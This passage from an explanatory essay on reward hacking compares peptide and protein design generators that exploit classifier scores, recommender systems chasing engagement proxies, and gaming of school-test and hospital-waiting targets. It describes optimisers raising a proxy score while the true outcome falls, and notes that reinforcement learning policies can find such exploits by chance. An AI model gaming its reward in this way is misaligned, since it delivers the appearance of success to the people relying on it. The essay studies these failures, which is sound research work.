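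A generator then replaced up to four amino acids in each of 149 test peptides. With the classifier's own probability as the reward, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.87 over 350 steps. $P_1$ rose only from 0.15 to 0.23, while $P_0$ fell from 0.35 to 0.23, so at the end the classifier still rated nearly a quarter of the known impermeable peptides at least as permeable as a typical new design.

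van Weesep and colleagues tried five rewards based on $P_0$ and $P_1$. The best gave 1 point for meeting both conditions and half a point for meeting one. Half of the valid peptides were confidently permeable after about 150 steps, the fastest result of any reward. A stricter version with no half points learned more slowly. Rewarding only $P_1$, or only a low $P_0$, did worse than the classifier's probability.

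The advantage is smaller when only distinct molecules are counted. The half-point reward produced the fewest distinct valid peptides, and it did not produce significantly more distinct peptides confidently predicted to be permeable than the ordinary reward did. Its confidence estimates were still useful as a warning for peptides of 9, 11 and 12 amino acids, which were scarce in the training data. The share of confident predictions at those lengths never reached half.

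Conformal prediction would probably not stop the generator from exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. The study measures how badly a peptide fits a label by

$$\alpha = \frac12 - \frac{\hat p_{\text{label}} - \hat p_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

where $\hat p$ is the classifier's probability. With two classes, this simplifies to $\alpha = 1 - \hat p_{\text{label}}$. Both $P_0$ and $P_1$ therefore depend only on the classifier's output, although the researchers averaged them over ten versions of the model. A spurious feature that makes the classifier more certain will raise $P_1$ and lower $P_0$ as well.

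The usual guarantee also assumes that new peptides come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and optimisation breaks that assumption. The 80% confidence level may therefore not hold for the designs, and nobody synthesised them to check. Van Weesep and colleagues suggest measuring fit by chemical similarity in future work, which would at least add a second, partly independent test of the designs.

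### Designs that reached the laboratory

Some designs work. Liu and Liu describe a 2019 project that used a generator to design inhibitors of the enzyme DDR1. Two of the inhibitors worked in cells, and one had favourable properties in mice. Rentosertib, a drug against fibrosis (the scarring of tissue) discovered with the help of AI, has been tested in a published Phase 2a clinical trial. These successes show that optimising imperfect scores can lead to useful molecules, but not how often it fails, because projects usually test only the candidates that survive further checks.

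*Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a better view of the failures because it reports tests of thousands of protein designs. The designs were variants of GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds antibodies. The researchers trained several kinds of neural network on the same binding measurements, searched for sequences with high predicted binding, and made those proteins in the laboratory. The networks still favoured different designs. Simpler networks were best at finding strong binders close to the training sequences. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in a sequence, could design proteins that still folded even when their sequences were much further from the training data, but these proteins no longer bound the antibody.

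Most molecular studies lack an independent measure like this one, which shows that a search can raise predicted binding while real binding disappears. A plausible explanation is that a protein usually has to fold before it can bind, so features that help GB1 fold accompany binding in the training data. A network that overweights those features will score a stable protein highly even after its binding site is lost. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the feature, so it is stronger evidence of reward hacking than evidence that the search exploited a particular shortcut.

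Combining several convolutional networks gave more reliable designs near the training sequences. Networks trained from different initial weights tend to make different errors far from the data, and a design needs high predictions from most of them to score well. An ensemble gives less protection when all its members overestimate the effect of the same feature, as with Langevin's three random forests.

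## Do recommender systems and human incentive schemes show the same shift between proxies?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, rely on proxies for satisfaction because no laboratory test can show whether someone was glad to have watched a video, as one can show whether a protein binds. Platforms have changed these proxies several times. Schools and hospitals have also had to work towards new targets, and their records allow better comparisons because the targets began on known dates and often applied in some places but not others.

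### From predictions to a feed

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a typical feed works. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates and ranks them. The goal of keeping users entertained doesn't determine which of two posts should come first, so the platform trains models on past behaviour to predict reactions it can measure. A typical score for showing item $i$ to user $u$ is

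$$s(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k(u,i)$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, such as a click or a reply, and engineers choose the weights $w_k$.

Showing the highest-scoring items is a form of best-of-$n$ selection. The ranking can show a misleading video to millions of people, although it can't create one. Video producers then learn what to make next. An exploit can therefore come from the model's selection, from the producers, or from both.

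A recommender system may fail even when its predictions are accurate. If a model predicts that 10% of viewers will click on a misleading thumbnail and 10% do, the mistake is treating clicks as satisfaction. Such failures are more like those of the hand-written traffic and glucose proxies than those of a reward model that has learned a shortcut. A model that predicts how viewers would rate a video in a survey is closer to the reward models for robots and images, because it learns from human judgements.

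### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to increase views. When it changed the design, it told creators that the old one had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and mentioned thumbnails showing cleavage. A later YouTube account describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights but keeps landing on videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Creators made the misleading thumbnails, and the ranking promoted them. This is probably exploitation of the view count, but YouTube published no measurements of satisfaction from that period.

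In 2012 YouTube started to favour videos that increased the total time people spent watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, while viewing time rose. Some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others lengthened theirs to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube warned both groups that their tactics might backfire, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session.

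The longer videos are the best sign in this history that a repair caused a new kind of gaming, since their makers were trying to increase watch time. However, YouTube didn't report how many creators did this or whether it improved their ranking, so we don't know whether they succeeded in exploiting the metric.

Watch time also rewards viewing that people regret. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes the director, Beaupré, on viewers who keep watching for a payoff that never comes. Three made-up videos show how a change of target could promote this problem:

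| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched per click | Share of minutes viewers value | Minutes per suggestion | Valued minutes per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Drawn-out story | 5% | 12 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Good highlights | 4% | 8 | 75% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

When a recommender switches from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time, it puts drawn-out videos first instead of those with misleading thumbnails. People would therefore see more drawn-out videos even if nobody made any new ones. YouTube could measure this effect by giving random groups of users different rankings and counting the drawn-out videos in each. It has not published such a comparison, so the public record shows only that regretted viewing followed clickbait, not whether the change of target caused the shift.

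YouTube next targeted "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five. Few viewers fill in surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone's answers and checks its predictions against real answers held back from training. The real answers keep coming in as the recommendations change, so they are a better check than a fixed test set, but they cover only people who answer surveys.

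*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks and viewing. It suggests using surveys to check whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction, and relying less on engagement if they don't. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms found that at least one of their models for predicting survey responses correlated with long-term retention. Predictions for other surveys did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. Retention is itself a proxy, since people may return to a service they wish they used less.

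Videos can satisfy viewers while misinforming them. YouTube gives the example of someone who enjoys videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore trained classifiers on human ratings of accuracy and potential harm, and in 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time that non-subscribers spent watching these videos through recommendations fell by 70%. There is little reason to think that the survey target led YouTube to recommend these videos, because YouTube found in its surveys that they satisfied only a very small share of viewers.

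In 2015, three years after the switch to watch time, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages. When it demoted such videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. The videos were therefore reducing the quantity that YouTube wanted to increase, even though the order of events might suggest that the new target had promoted them. The ranking may still have promoted them by mistake, for instance if they held people's attention at first but made them less likely to come back.

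### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook removed a single term from its ranking score. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The next year, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the company's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, low-quality news or toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction and eventually set it to zero. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence (Nieman Lab, 2021).

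Other posts must have replaced the angry ones, because people still had feeds to scroll through. The replacements did better on the outcomes Facebook measured. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether posts that provoked heated comments or other strong reactions became more common, so a shift to another proxy remains possible.

Another of Facebook's repairs failed because post scores had no upper limit. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. The uncapped docking term in molecular design had the same weakness.

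### Engagement against stated preferences

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

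The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
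| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological ranking. For political tweets, the proxy therefore rose while stated preference fell. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition if the chronological feed is the reference policy and stated preference is the true outcome. It isn't reward hacking for tweets as a whole, because users slightly preferred the engagement ranking.

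In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers to the preference question and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards the other side.

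Both rankings drew on the same tweets for the same users, so changing the target caused this shift. It is less clear that the shift counts as a new exploit. Users said they wanted these tweets, so agreement with their politics is a spurious feature only if the true outcome includes more than what each user wants, such as contact with opposing views. The ranking also used users' actual answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained to predict those answers would learn shortcuts.

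The small pool may have contributed to the side effect. Engagement ranking had chosen half of the tweets, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues added a second criterion, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile and, at least in this pool, no longer showed extra content from the reader's own side.

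Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated which kind of engagement was responsible. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15.

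Likes and reposts generally matched people's values. Replies matched them less well, and among Democrats they went slightly against those values, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, if every other reaction counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. The engagement data came from only 149 people, and the study doesn't show what would happen if X lowered the weight on replies.

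### School tests in Chicago

When an incentive scheme is introduced, researchers can study its effects on both rewarded and unrewarded work. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, studied a policy that Chicago's public schools introduced in 1996–97. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils met national norms on the reading section of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, the school went on probation, and its staff could eventually lose their jobs. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up to the next grade.

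Jacob compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large cities in the Midwest that had no similar policy:

| Outcome | Role in the policy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa test, mathematics | Rewarded | +0.35 standard deviations |
| Iowa test, reading | Rewarded | +0.25 standard deviations |
| Illinois state test | Not rewarded | No comparable jump |
| Science and social studies | Not rewarded | Rose, but by a quarter to a half as much as mathematics and reading |
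| Special education placements | Can exempt pupils or exclude their scores | +14% to +24% |
| Pupils repeating grades 4, 5 and 7 | Can delay a later high-stakes test | +150% to +200% in the first year |

The details suggest that teachers prepared pupils for this particular test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on harder skills, such as estimation and problem-solving. In reading, the share rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 points on the last fifth, which suggests that pupils kept up their effort for longer. Some of the gain is real learning, and scores on the state test also kept rising. But after Jacob adjusted for existing trends, the policy's estimated effect on those scores was slightly negative.

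Schools under more pressure also responded more strongly. Among sixth-graders already at risk of placement in special education, placements rose by 50% at the lowest-performing schools, by about 32% at middling schools, and not at all at the best schools. This pattern closely follows the threat of probation, so a general change in attitudes to special education is unlikely to explain it.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. Cheating accounted for very little of the city's overall gain.

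Before 1995, Chicago's schools seem to have treated the state test as the one that mattered, and their pupils were catching up on it with pupils in other Illinois cities. When the city attached consequences to the Iowa test, scores jumped on that test instead. Jacob mentions the state test's earlier stakes as one possible explanation for the progress on it. If that is right, the gains moved from one test to the other when the target changed, much as creators tried to follow YouTube's changing target.

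The study gives good causal evidence that effort moved towards a rewarded measure, as the multitask model predicts. It isn't evidence of relocation, because Chicago opened several loopholes at once and Jacob did not study the closing of one. To test for relocation, the city could have counted special education pupils' scores in some randomly chosen schools, then checked whether those schools made more pupils repeat a grade than the other schools did.

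### Hospital waiting times in England

An English policy produced a large improvement, and researchers found no harmful shift. From 2000, the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment and lowered it in stages from 18 months to six. Managers of hospitals that missed the target could lose their jobs. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime.

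Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, so they hadn't shortened the list just by turning people away. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change significantly. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, and none of the mortality measures got worse.

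Hospitals did use one loophole. Patients they suspended or removed from the list didn't count towards the target. But when the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, an average hospital responded mainly by treating people. In the next quarter, it admitted about 40 more patients, removed 14 more and suspended 8 more.

Hospitals probably did not exploit a second apparent loophole, the target's exclusion of "planned" admissions such as a course of chemotherapy. The share of planned admissions rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to Scotland, which looks like relabelling, but the rise began before the targets, and hospitals under more pressure did not classify more patients as planned. Without the comparison between hospitals, the rise would have looked like gaming caused by the policy.

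Propper and colleagues suggest that staff agreed with the goal, that hospitals had time to reorganise, and that extra money helped. More resources would reduce the competition between tasks that the multitask model depends on. But the study's mortality figures cover only patients whom hospitals treated. Some patients removed from the lists may never have received treatment, and the data don't cover what happened to them.

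A target can also improve the true outcome despite obvious gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the rule that English emergency departments must admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours. Recorded departures spiked sharply at four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimated the distribution of waits without the rule and concluded that the rule had shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8%.

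Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. The additional admissions used few hospital resources, so many seem to have been made just to end the recorded wait. They still raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. Across patients of different severity, the reduction varied with how much the rule had shortened waits, but not with how much it had increased admissions, so the shorter waits probably saved the lives.

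The outcome people wanted improved, but with an unwanted side effect, as with the robots that learned to open both the right drawer and the wrong one. The estimate for hospitals is less direct because there were no systematic data on waits before the rule. It assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were similar to the others.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Teachers, managers and video creators can understand a measure and choose to game it. Some Chicago teachers held pupils back before they reached the grade with the important test, which requires planning at least a year ahead. YouTube creators changed their videos based on what they believed about the ranking. A reinforcement learning policy can find an exploit by chance, without understanding the measure. How quickly people find loopholes is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a trained model will find them.

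People may also hold back from gaming a measure for reasons the measure doesn't include. English hospital staff had professional and moral reasons to look after emergency patients, whatever the target for other patients. Training a policy only on a score provides no comparable protection for unrewarded outcomes, although a penalty for departing from the reference policy may preserve some good behavior. The lack of a harmful shift in English hospitals is therefore weak evidence that a robot or an image generator would avoid one.

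Recommender systems combine both kinds of optimisation, which makes their side effects harder to measure. Milli and colleagues kept the tweets fixed to isolate the effect of the ranking from any change in what people wrote. Ordinary platform experiments also mostly miss how creators respond, because they give the new ranking to a small random group of users, and most of each creator's audience still sees the old one. Creators have a strong reason to adapt only once everyone gets the new ranking, and by then there is no comparison group.
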